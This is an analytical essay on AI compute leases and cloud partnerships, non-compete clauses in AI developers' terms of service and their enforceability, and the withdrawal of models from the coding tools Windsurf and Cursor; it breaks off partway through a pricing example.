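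In practice, a separate right to act on harm overlaps with the 90-day exit, which requires no reason. After the initial period, SpaceX can end the lease for safety, profit or dislike without saying why. The separate right would add something only if it let SpaceX act during the initial period or in less than 90 days. Acting sooner would matter in an emergency, because a dangerous system could otherwise keep running for three months.

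The condition is a weak safety measure. Even an immediate cut-off wouldn't stop a harmful model that was already running elsewhere, and Anthropic could move its most important work to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from which it also rents computing power. But losing Colossus would slow Anthropic's training and force it to turn customers away, which would hurt a competitor of Grok whether or not the accusation was true. The condition might therefore be a fairly strong bargaining threat.

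### The lease after 180 days

The first 180 days ended in early November 2026, and by then the two companies had enlarged the deal. Anthropic disclosed in October that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on contracts running into 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. Either side could give notice, again of 90 days, from January 2027 under one agreement and from March 2027 under the other.

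The headline figure of $120.5 billion is again a maximum, because these terms would allow both agreements to end by the end of June 2027. Anthropic would then pay at most $22 billion for the seven months from December, at $3.1 billion a month. That is less than a fifth of the headline figure, though Anthropic also pays for the months before December.

Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) said on 17 November that nobody had reported a cancellation notice. A few days earlier, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts had circulated, saying that the lease would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but he expected the opposite. In July, Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) had reported his promise not to sabotage Anthropic. Anthropic still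 supplies its models to Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX has bought.

How much power SpaceX gains from its right to cancel depends on the market for compute. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could cancel during a shortage and offer the same capacity at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic almost no choice but to pay. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow data-centre construction. Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, since SpaceX would lose income if compute became cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

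Palihapitiya's prices look too high. Two or three times $3.1 billion is $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month, whereas Anthropic's revenue averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026. That revenue has been growing fast, but Anthropic couldn't pay far more for computing power than it earns from it for long. SpaceX would also risk a great deal, because it made 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, listed in its filing as Customer B and identified by Bloomberg's source as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

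A sudden end to the SpaceX agreements would probably hurt Anthropic more than SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the agreements can end before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. Some of that capacity depends on other companies' financing, buildings or permits. SpaceX could look for new customers while computing power is scarce, but Anthropic would have to find hundreds of thousands of chips in three months.

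SpaceX's stated need for the capacity has also become less convincing. The company said in its filing that it had enough for both its own AI work and its tenants, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from those rentals, and Musk had given paying tenants priority over internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. That could change if Grok began to earn more than renting out the compute.

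### The cloud partnerships that the FTC examined

SpaceX entered this business later than the large cloud companies. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google bought stakes in Anthropic in 2023. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered these five companies to provide information about the deals. Its staff published the findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers, in return for large stakes and, in some cases, a share of revenue.

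Exclusivity was strictest between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI ran its research, products and API on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A business that wanted OpenAI's models from a cloud company had to get them from Microsoft. Anthropic was freer, because it named Amazon its primary cloud and training partner but also used Google's chips, and Amazon and Google both sold access to Claude. Amazon's customers got some features first, including the ability to adapt new Claude models with their own data.

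The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud, which makes an investment cheaper than it looks. Roytburg puts the cloud companies' profit margin on AI developers at 30% or more. If a cloud company invests $10 billion and the developer spends all of it on that company's services, the services cost $7 billion to provide at a 30% margin. The investor has then paid $7 billion for shares priced at $10 billion, and it can also report $10 billion of extra sales.

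The partners had the right to be consulted about some of the developers' important decisions, and in some cases had limited rights of control. These rights varied in strength. Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while regulators were examining the partnership.

Finally, the cloud companies could get information about the developers that other competitors could not. The FTC's staff gave as examples technical details of the models, information useful for designing chips, and financial data. All three investors make their own AI products, so this information could help them copy a partner's methods or time a competing launch.

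The staff warned that such terms might make compute and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, and might make it expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic to change clouds. They did not find that any company had broken the law. The five commissioners agreed to publish the report, but two, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of it.

### How the contracts have changed

Microsoft began to loosen its exclusivity in January 2025, in the week after the report came out, by letting OpenAI buy new capacity from others if Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. In October 2025 it gave up that right too. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon days later. Azure remained the only cloud that could sell OpenAI's models through an API until April 2026,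 when a further agreement let OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. The agreement also made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, non-exclusive.

The FTC's report may have contributed, but so did OpenAI's need for more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build for it. Microsoft appears to have given up exclusivity in return for the $250 billion purchase.

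Anthropic has gone from two large cloud partners to at least four suppliers on this scale. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. The table combines figures from Anthropic's public prospectus, as reported in Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars*, with figures from an earlier draft, as listed in Parekh's *AI* (2026).

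| Supplier | Anthropic's spending commitment | Early exit | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | either side, on 90 days' notice from January or March 2027 | competitor |
| Google | $111 billion (draft) | mostly none | investor, competitor, customer |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | mostly none | investor, competitor, customer |
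| Microsoft | $31 billion (draft) | mostly none | investor, competitor, customer |

Anthropic can generally leave a computing contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. It must pay even for capacity it doesn't use, Infobae reported. The amended prospectus of 10 November listed about $900.9 billion in total commitments to suppliers, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

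Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on the company meeting revenue targets, and that part of Amazon's funding depends on amounts of computing capacity. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which limits its influence as a shareholder but not as a supplier. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, capacity thresholds and chip prices in the published agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the conditions are.

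Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of IOU, in place of cash rent for chips. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years (1.0225<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1.56). Anthropic gets chips years before it has to pay cash for them, but it will owe Broadcom considerably more if its revenue is lower than expected.

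These are commercial terms, and the companies have mostly defended them as such, but the terms may also affect safety. A developer that loses funding if it misses a revenue target has a reason to release a profitable model on schedule, even when its own tests suggest a delay. Large fixed payments for compute create the same incentive. This incentive deserves as much attention at Anthropic as at OpenAI, because Anthropic has presented itself as unusually willing to put safety before speed.

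### Foreclosure or a way to pay for data centres

Critics fear that the partnerships could shut out rival developers and rival clouds. A cloud company could give scarce chips to the developer it partly owns and leave other developers waiting, which is plausible because the three investors own a large part of the world's AI compute. It could also keep its partner's models off other clouds, so that business customers who wanted those models would have to move their data and other software to its own cloud. Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI closely matches this second concern.

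Defenders reply that nobody would have built the data centres without such terms. In 2019 OpenAI had little revenue and wanted machines that few other customers needed. A cloud company that built them risked being left with expensive, idle equipment if OpenAI failed or took its business elsewhere. An exclusive contract or a promise to spend reduced that risk, and a stake in OpenAI let the cloud company share in its success. Developers got computing power they couldn't have paid for in cash. Without the partnerships there might have been fewer frontier developers, and Google, which had its own chips and money, would have faced less competition.

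This reply is convincing about spending commitments but less so about exclusivity. When Microsoft gave up its first claim on OpenAI's new capacity, it received a $250 billion order and kept its stake. By 2025, then, a promise to buy could replace exclusivity and still support very large investments. Amazon and Google also invested billions in Anthropic without keeping Claude to themselves. These deals suggest that Microsoft's exclusivity had lost much of its justification some time before it ended, though a promise to buy may not have been enough in 2019, when OpenAI's would have been worth much less.

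The worst predictions about OpenAI and Anthropic have not come true. Each buys from several clouds, Microsoft now invests in both, and neither looks captive to one supplier. The terms may still harm other companies. A new cloud provider can't easily win work that Anthropic has already promised to Amazon, even at a much lower price, because Anthropic would still have to pay Amazon for that capacity. The newcomer can compete only for growth beyond the existing commitments. That market is large while demand is rising quickly, which is partly how SpaceX got in, but it could shrink to almost nothing in a slump.

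Small developers are in the weakest position. They compete for chips with companies that have reserved capacity up to ten years ahead, and they can't offer a cloud company a stake worth billions. The waiting lists are private, so it is hard to establish how often a cloud company has turned away a small developer in favour of its partner, as it is with Nvidia.

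## Contract terms against building competing models

Anthropic rents chips from its competitors but forbids its own customers to use Claude to compete with it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX impose similar restrictions, but these non-compete clauses differ a good deal in what they forbid, and the differences help to show whose interests they serve.

### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI's contract for business customers forbids them to use a model's answers, or "outputs", to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Its consumer terms of January 2026 contain a similar ban. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* go further by forbidding customers to use Claude to build any competing product or service, with or without its own model. An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bans only developing models that compete with Google's service.

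SpaceX now sells its models through a company called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid business customers from training any AI system, competing or not, on outputs unless their order form allows it. Meta, the open-weight developer in this comparison, lets users train other models on outputs under its April 2025 licence for Llama 4, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama".

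| Supplier | What the clause forbids | Whom it binds | Outputs passed to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | training competing models | businesses and consumers | a business must not let its own users do it |
| Anthropic | building any competing product or service | businesses, with a similar ban for consumers | a business must not support anyone else's attempt |
| Google | developing competing models | businesses, with a different ban for consumers | the clause does not mention them |
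| SpaceXSI | training any AI system | businesses; consumers have a separate use policy | a business must not permit anyone else to do it |
| Meta (Llama 4) | nothing, but it sets a naming rule | everyone who accepts the licence | the naming rule binds only those who accept the licence |

Some suppliers have changed how much they forbid. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from developing machine-learning models of any kind. Google's API terms are now narrower, but since 2024 its general terms, which cover consumers, have forbidden using AI-generated content from its services to develop machine-learning models. xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses used to forbid developing anything similar to or competitive with its service, which SpaceXSI has replaced with its ban on training. Meta's April 2024 licence for Llama 3 forbade using outputs to improve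 any other large language model, but Meta dropped the ban three months later with Llama 3.1.

In business contracts the restriction is partly mutual. Anthropic promises not to train on what its business customers send or receive, and OpenAI won't do so unless the customer agrees. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) offer less protection, giving the company a permanent licence to use what users submit for any purpose, though logged-in users can opt out of model training.

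### An email sorter and a general assistant

Suppose an online shop uses a supplier's model to label 50,000 customer emails as orders, complaints or refund requests. The shop trains a small system on those labels to sort its own email. A year later, it starts selling a general assistant that can draft letters, answer questions and write code. Whether the shop has broken its contract depends on the supplier's terms and on how the shop made the assistant.

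| Supplier | Email sorter trained on the answers, for the shop's own use | Assistant with a new model trained on the answers | Assistant running on another company's model, with software that the supplier's model helped to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | allowed | breach | allowed |
| Anthropic | probably allowed | breach | breach |
| Google | probably allowed | breach | probably allowed |
| SpaceXSI | breach | breach | allowed by this clause |
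| Meta (Llama 4) | allowed | allowed under the naming rule | allowed |

OpenAI's business contract makes an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided customers don't distribute or sell them. The shop's email sorter qualifies, but it would lose the exception if the shop built it into its assistant and sold both together. The shop would then have to argue that the sorter doesn't compete with OpenAI, whose own models can sort emails. The ban in OpenAI's consumer terms has no such exception, so a shopkeeper using an ordinary ChatGPT account would need that argument even for a sorter that was never sold.

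Anthropic's contract doesn't define "competing", so it's unclear whether the clause covers a sorter that the shop keeps to itself. The sorter takes no customers from Anthropic, but it replaces requests to Claude that the shop would otherwise have paid for. The general assistant would more clearly breach the clause, even if the shop had used Claude only to write the software. The contract is harder to interpret when Claude runs the assistant, because one clause lets customers power their own products with Claude and another forbids products that compete with it, as a general assistant plainly does.

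None of these clauses prohibits the shop from selling an assistant it built without the supplier's help. They restrict what customers do with the model and its answers, not which markets customers enter.

The clauses are weakest once outputs pass from the customer to someone else. If the shop put its labelled emails online, a start-up with no contract could download them and train a rival model without breaking any promise. SpaceXSI could probably accuse the shop of permitting this, but Anthropic would have to show that the shop had supported the start-up's attempt, which would be difficult if the two had never heard of each other.

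### Henderson and Lemley on enforcement

Peter Henderson of Princeton University and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that developers might lose if they tried to enforce such terms in court. They note that customers regularly break the terms, and that developers had suspended some accounts but had not sought damages or a court order. Lemley was representing Meta in a copyright case over AI training when the article appeared, so he was not wholly disinterested, but readers can check the argument against the contracts and the case law.

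OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all say that the customer owns the outputs, and they transfer to the customer any rights they might have in them. After that transfer, they can't easily use ownership to control how the outputs are used. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer complies with the contract, perhaps to keep some control over customers who break it.

That condition matters only if the developer has a right to withhold the model or its answers, and under American copyright law it may not have one. Copyright protects works by human authors. A model's answer has no human author, apart from anything the user contributed, so the developer probably never had a copyright in it. Henderson and Lemley think the same is largely true of a model's parameters, which an automated process produces. Without copyright, a developer lacks its best legal claim against people who never agreed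 to its terms, and it cannot seek statutory damages, which courts can award without proof of loss.

The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but US copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that limited the use of telephone listings with no copyright protection, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who accept it. More recent decisions have rejected similar claims. In 2022 another appeals court ruled against the lyrics website Genius, which claimed that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a case by X against Bright Data, a company that collects public web pages, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts it didn't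 own. Henderson and Lemley expect this trend to cause problems for AI developers too.

They think bans on competition are even harder to defend than bans on harmful use. OpenAI and Anthropic apply California law to most customers outside Europe, and California voids many agreements that stop someone from carrying on a lawful business. The rule is milder for agreements between companies. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should ask whether such a restraint is reasonable, weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. A clause that stops a customer from copying a model cheaply might pass that test, but one that stops the customer from using Claude to write unrelated software for a rival product looks harder to justify.

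Even a developer that won its case might not recover much. It would have to prove how much business it lost because of the breach, which is hard because the rival may have trained on many sources and might have succeeded anyway. The contracts also limit damages. Suppose a customer paid $200,000 in the past year and built a rival that cost the developer $5 million in profits. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits for both sides and cap other damages at the year's fees, so Anthropic could recover none of the $5 million and at most $200,000 for other losses. OpenAI's terms let it claim lost profits when a customer breaks its restrictions, and their cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, so OpenAI could seek the full $5 million if it proved that the customer broke the rule deliberately.

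Both companies can also ask a court to order a customer to stop, but suspending the account is faster. Anthropic may suspend an account if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the non-compete clause, and the contract frees it from liability for the customer's losses. A business that has built its product on Claude could lose far more from a suspension than from any court-awarded damages. The weakness of the law matters less in this case, because the supplier can act without first winning a lawsuit.

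A buyer with enough bargaining power can refuse a term that allows suspension for breach of contract. OpenAI's contract for US federal agencies, which the government's procurement agency approved in April 2026, keeps the ban on training competing models word for word but removes breach as a ground for suspension. OpenAI can suspend an agency only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency.

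### Replies and later rulings

Developers can reply that a promise about something can be valid even if nobody owns it. An employee may promise not to repeat facts that nobody owns, and courts often enforce such promises. This argument is strongest against a large company that negotiated its contract with legal advice, and weakest against someone who clicked "I agree". Developers could also turn to laws on trade secrets or unauthorised computer access, though Henderson and Lemley consider the latter of limited use here. A customer who pays for answers has not obviously broken into anything, though one who opened thousands of accounts under false names might have.

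Terms can also deter people without a lawsuit. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training Alpaca, a small model, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They allowed only non-commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade building competing models. Henderson and Lemley consider it a drawback that such terms deter honest researchers. They accept that weak terms leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful uses, but they want legislators to decide which uses to forbid.

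Later rulings support part of their argument. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright. The applicant had named a machine as the only author, so the judges didn't decide how much a person must add to a model's answer. A month earlier, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge in Delaware had ruled against a start-up that trained a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. Ross appealed. Unlike a model's answers, Westlaw's summaries were written by human editors, so Thomson Reuters could sue for copyright infringement and didn't need a non-compete clause.

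No American court appears to have ruled on whether a non-compete clause in an AI developer's contract is enforceable. One reason is that the contracts send most disputes to private arbitration, which produces few public decisions. The clauses could therefore remain in use for years without a judge ruling on them.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude from OpenAI

In the best-known use of such a clause, Anthropic cut off API access for OpenAI, another frontier developer, on 29 July 2025. *Wired* reported the decision on 1 August in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5's launch, and called this a direct violation of the terms.

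OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, described a different use, saying that comparing competitors' systems with one's own was standard industry practice and helped to improve safety. She called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. *Wired*'s sources said that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and tested it on coding, writing and dangerous requests, such as those about self-harm. They said it then compared the results with those of its own models and made adjustments.

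Both accounts may be true, since a company of OpenAI's size can use Claude for both programming and testing. If its staff used Claude to write software for OpenAI's products, they probably broke Anthropic's clause, which they could do without training a model on Claude's answers. The same conduct would less clearly breach OpenAI's own contract, which covers only the use of outputs to develop competing models. This weakens OpenAI's point about its own API, because its contract restricted customers less than Anthropic's did.

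Nulty said that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking, meaning standard tests of ability, and for safety evaluation. This sensibly limited the harm. The two companies had tested each other's models for safety that summer and published the results in late August. But in November 2026 Anthropic's non-compete clause still did not mention testing, so a competitor that wants to run tests needs Anthropic's permission. Testing is also hard to separate from development when a company uses the results to improve its next model.

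Anthropic's public complaint was about its contract and a competitor's use of its tools, not a danger to the public. That and the timing, just before GPT-5, make commercial interest the more likely explanation. Anthropic may also have treated OpenAI more harshly than other rivals, but this is less certain. Read literally, the clause could prohibit some of what engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft do with Claude. Those companies may have private permission, and Anthropic has good reason not to offend them because they are its investors and suppliers.

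### Whether safety explains the clauses

On a help page, Anthropic has given two reasons for its clause. It said that customers who train rival models on Claude's outputs use Anthropic's investment to undermine its products, and that it has put a lot of work into making Claude safe. The safety argument is that a copy may gain the original's skills without its safeguards. The developer's safety classifiers run on its own servers, so a model trained on the original's answers does not acquire them. A copy learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training examples include refusals or its maker separately teaches it to refuse.

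Some evidence supports this. Alpaca's makers said they had not designed adequate safety measures and that the model wasn't ready for general use. Qi and colleagues, including Henderson, found a related problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them further on harmless examples. Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both became more likely to comply with harmful requests. A customer could therefore produce a less safe model without intending to, even from harmless answers.

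This justifies concern about training on outputs, but it doesn't explain why the restriction should depend on competition. OpenAI's clause forbids rivals from using its outputs to train a general model, even one with excellent safeguards. To stop a company from training a dangerous model that it never sells and that doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, OpenAI would have to rely on its usage policy instead. The exception for classifiers has the same flaw, because selling an email sorter doesn't make it more dangerous.

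The safety reason explains Anthropic's wider clause even less well. The clause forbids customers from using Claude to help write a note-taking application that competes with one of Anthropic's products, even though this doesn't copy Claude's abilities, so there is no risk of a copy that lacks safeguards. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic doesn't want to help its competitors, which is a normal commercial aim but not a safety measure.

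SpaceXSI's rule addresses the stated danger more closely, because it covers every system that a customer trains on outputs, including dangerous ones that compete with no one. But it also forbids the harmless email sorter, and SpaceXSI can waive it in an order form without applying any published safety test.

Broad wording is arguably easier to apply, because a supplier can see a customer's requests but not what the customer is building with the answers. Fifty thousand labelled emails might be used to train an email sorter or something much more capable. A broad ban lets the supplier act without proving the customer's purpose. However, the supplier could get much of the same protection from a narrower term that forbade training general-purpose models on outputs unless the customer showed that they had adequate safeguards. That term would allow the note-taking application and the email sorter.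 It would also allow rivals with adequate safeguards to train competing models, which may be why the suppliers haven't adopted it.

No wording will stop a developer willing to break the contract, and suppliers blame Chinese developers in particular for large-scale distillation. Others can legally get training data from Llama 4 or from DeepSeek's R1, whose licence expressly permits distillation. The clauses mainly restrain law-abiding companies that need the strongest model available, which are also the customers most likely to add their own safeguards.

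## The withdrawal of models from Windsurf and Cursor

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to withdraw their models from two customers, Windsurf and Cursor, that they had not accused of breaking a non-compete clause, because a competitor had bought the customer or was expected to. Both customers made code editors in which programmers can ask an AI model to write or fix code. They bought access to models from several developers and resold it to programmers. Anthropic and OpenAI also sold their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

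### Anthropic and Windsurf

In the spring of 2025, news reports said OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models that May, it gave Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot direct access to the models, but not Windsurf, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025).

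In early June Anthropic also withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf said it got less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). It could still get some capacity through other providers, but not enough to meet demand. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Windsurf had been willing to pay Anthropic for the full capacity.

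Within days, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, gave the reported purchase as his main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to focus on customers who would keep working with it.

The expected change of owner explains Anthropic's choice of Windsurf much better than the shortage of computing power does. The shortage explains why Anthropic might have had to turn somebody away, but not why it chose Windsurf while it was supplying three similar tools. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with an API key bought directly from Anthropic. A request takes the same computing power whoever pays for it, so the withdrawal saved capacity only if the extra trouble and cost put people off. Kaplan did not claim that Windsurf was dangerous, so there is no safety reason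 to test.

OpenAI's purchase later fell through. Windsurf had lost its supply because of a takeover that never happened.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX took control of Cursor in stages. In April 2026 the two companies announced a partnership in which SpaceX could buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX chose to buy in June. On 8 July it announced Grok 4.5, a model it created with Cursor, as PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* reported. It completed the purchase on 14 August.

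On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. Until then Cursor could keep using the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI was using a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract when the other gets a new owner.

OpenAI explained its decision in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also said that more capable AI gave it "a new level of accountability" for making sure that customers used Astra within its terms.

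The evidence for one of the breaches is strong. Under cross-examination in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). That training broke OpenAI's non-compete clause, and Musk had nothing obvious to gain by admitting it. SpaceX now owned both xAI and Cursor, which received OpenAI's outputs in bulk.

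OpenAI's other example was Twitter, which it said had broken its contract after Musk bought the company. OpenAI did not describe the breach but linked to a 2023 newspaper article. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Musk had once cut OpenAI off in a similar way. If OpenAI meant that incident, the example suggests that a Musk company might stop supplying a partner, but not that it would misuse a partner's models.

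Cursor's position made the worry about distillation reasonable. In IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the analyst Arnal Dayaratna notes that Cursor can generate many answers from OpenAI's models on writing, debugging and reviewing code, which are valuable training data for a rival coding model, but that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing them.

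Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were talking. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less.

Truell had a reason to make the loss look small, and outsiders cannot check his figure. His figure also measures traffic, not customers. A programmer who uses an OpenAI model once a week for the hardest problem adds little traffic but may still mind losing access to the model.

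### The extension and the December agreement

The cutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" at the end of the month. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product and added the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

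OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by the two companies. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI also gave no details of the protections, so it's unclear whether they are promises, inspections or technical barriers.

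This matters because SpaceX had the same owner and the same record in December as in August. The OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux had said of the cutoff, "It boils down to trust." Another promise from a company expected to break its promises is worth little. A technical barrier could be worth more because it would not depend on SpaceX's honesty. For example, OpenAI might monitor requests for signs that someone is collecting answers in bulk.

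OpenAI may instead have changed its mind for financial reasons. Clubic relays guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, but stresses that nothing confirms them.

### What the dates suggest

12 November was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed its purchase. OpenAI said that its contract allowed a limited time to cancel after a change of control and that it had chosen the latest date it could. The contract is not public, but the dates are consistent with a right to cancel within 90 days of a takeover. If the contract included that right, OpenAI had to use it that autumn or lose it, so the date of its notice is weak evidence of its motive.

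The clause may also explain why OpenAI kept supplying Cursor while Cursor was helping to build Grok 4.5. The outputs of OpenAI's models could already have reached a competitor then, but OpenAI may have had no contractual right to stop supplying Cursor before the purchase.

OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, although each extra week would have given SpaceX more answers to train on. OpenAI seems to have thought that stopping suddenly would do more harm than accepting that risk for another eleven weeks, at least with its existing models. It withheld Astra immediately, which fits its stated concern about more capable models but also gave programmers who wanted OpenAI's best model a reason to try Codex.

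Anthropic acted much earlier in a takeover, while Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic wanting to weaken a competitor to Claude Code, which had been on sale for only a few months. But Anthropic supplied Cursor and Copilot, which also competed with Claude Code, so the expected sale of Windsurf to OpenAI remains the better explanation.

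### Why Cursor kept Claude

Anthropic treated Cursor quite differently. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But SpaceX, like OpenAI, competes with Anthropic, so selling Claude to a tool that SpaceX already owned should have been just as odd as selling it to one that OpenAI might own.

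IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Windsurf and Cursor differently because it leases computing power from SpaceX. This is an inference from the difference in treatment, and neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed it. No published term makes the lease depend on Cursor's access to Claude. The explanation is still plausible, because a sudden end to the lease would have hurt Anthropic badly.

Anthropic may have had other reasons to keep supplying Cursor. Claude already handled a large share of Cursor's traffic, so Anthropic would have lost a lot of revenue by withdrawing. It also had more computing power in 2026 than when it turned Windsurf away. And it had made an exception for a competitor's partner before, when it supplied Claude 4 to GitHub Copilot, whose owner, Microsoft, was a major investor in OpenAI. These reasons are all commercial, and Anthropic appears to weigh what a customer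 is worth to it rather than apply a rule against supplying competitors.

OpenAI also treated SpaceX differently from other companies with competing models. It sells its models through the clouds of Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop AI models. OpenAI can answer that neither company has admitted to training on its outputs. That is a relevant difference, but Musk, who runs SpaceX, had also just sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost. Because the admission and the feud both involve Musk, comparing SpaceX with other customers can't show which of them explains the different treatment.

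### Less drastic terms

OpenAI could have kept supplying its existing models, held back Astra, and asked SpaceX to promise not to store the answers or train on them, with an independent auditor to check. The December agreement may resemble this. The companies found an acceptable arrangement in about three months, which is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not need to end the supply completely. However, SpaceX may have agreed to stronger protections only because it faced a cutoff, and the technical measures may not have existed in August.

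The planned cutoff was also only partial, because OpenAI would have let programmers keep using its models in Cursor with their own API keys. The models' answers would still have appeared inside software that SpaceX owned, so some risk of copying would have remained. IDC argues that the keys would nevertheless have helped OpenAI, because each programmer would have had a direct contract with it and it could have traced misuse more easily. On that view, the change would have given OpenAI both some protection and a direct relationship with Cursor's customers.

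Anthropic could have taken a milder approach with Windsurf by waiting until OpenAI had actually bought it, or by reducing the supply over several months. During a shortage, either choice would have left less capacity for other customers, but supplying a paying customer for a few more weeks would probably not have harmed those customers much.

### When refusing a rival's tool pays

A developer that sells both a model and a coding tool earns money when programmers use its model through a rival's tool, but it usually earns more from a direct subscriber. Suppose, with invented figures, that it makes $20 a month from each programmer who uses the model through the rival's tool and $60 from each direct subscriber. If the rival has 1,000 such programmers, supplying them brings in $20,000 a month.

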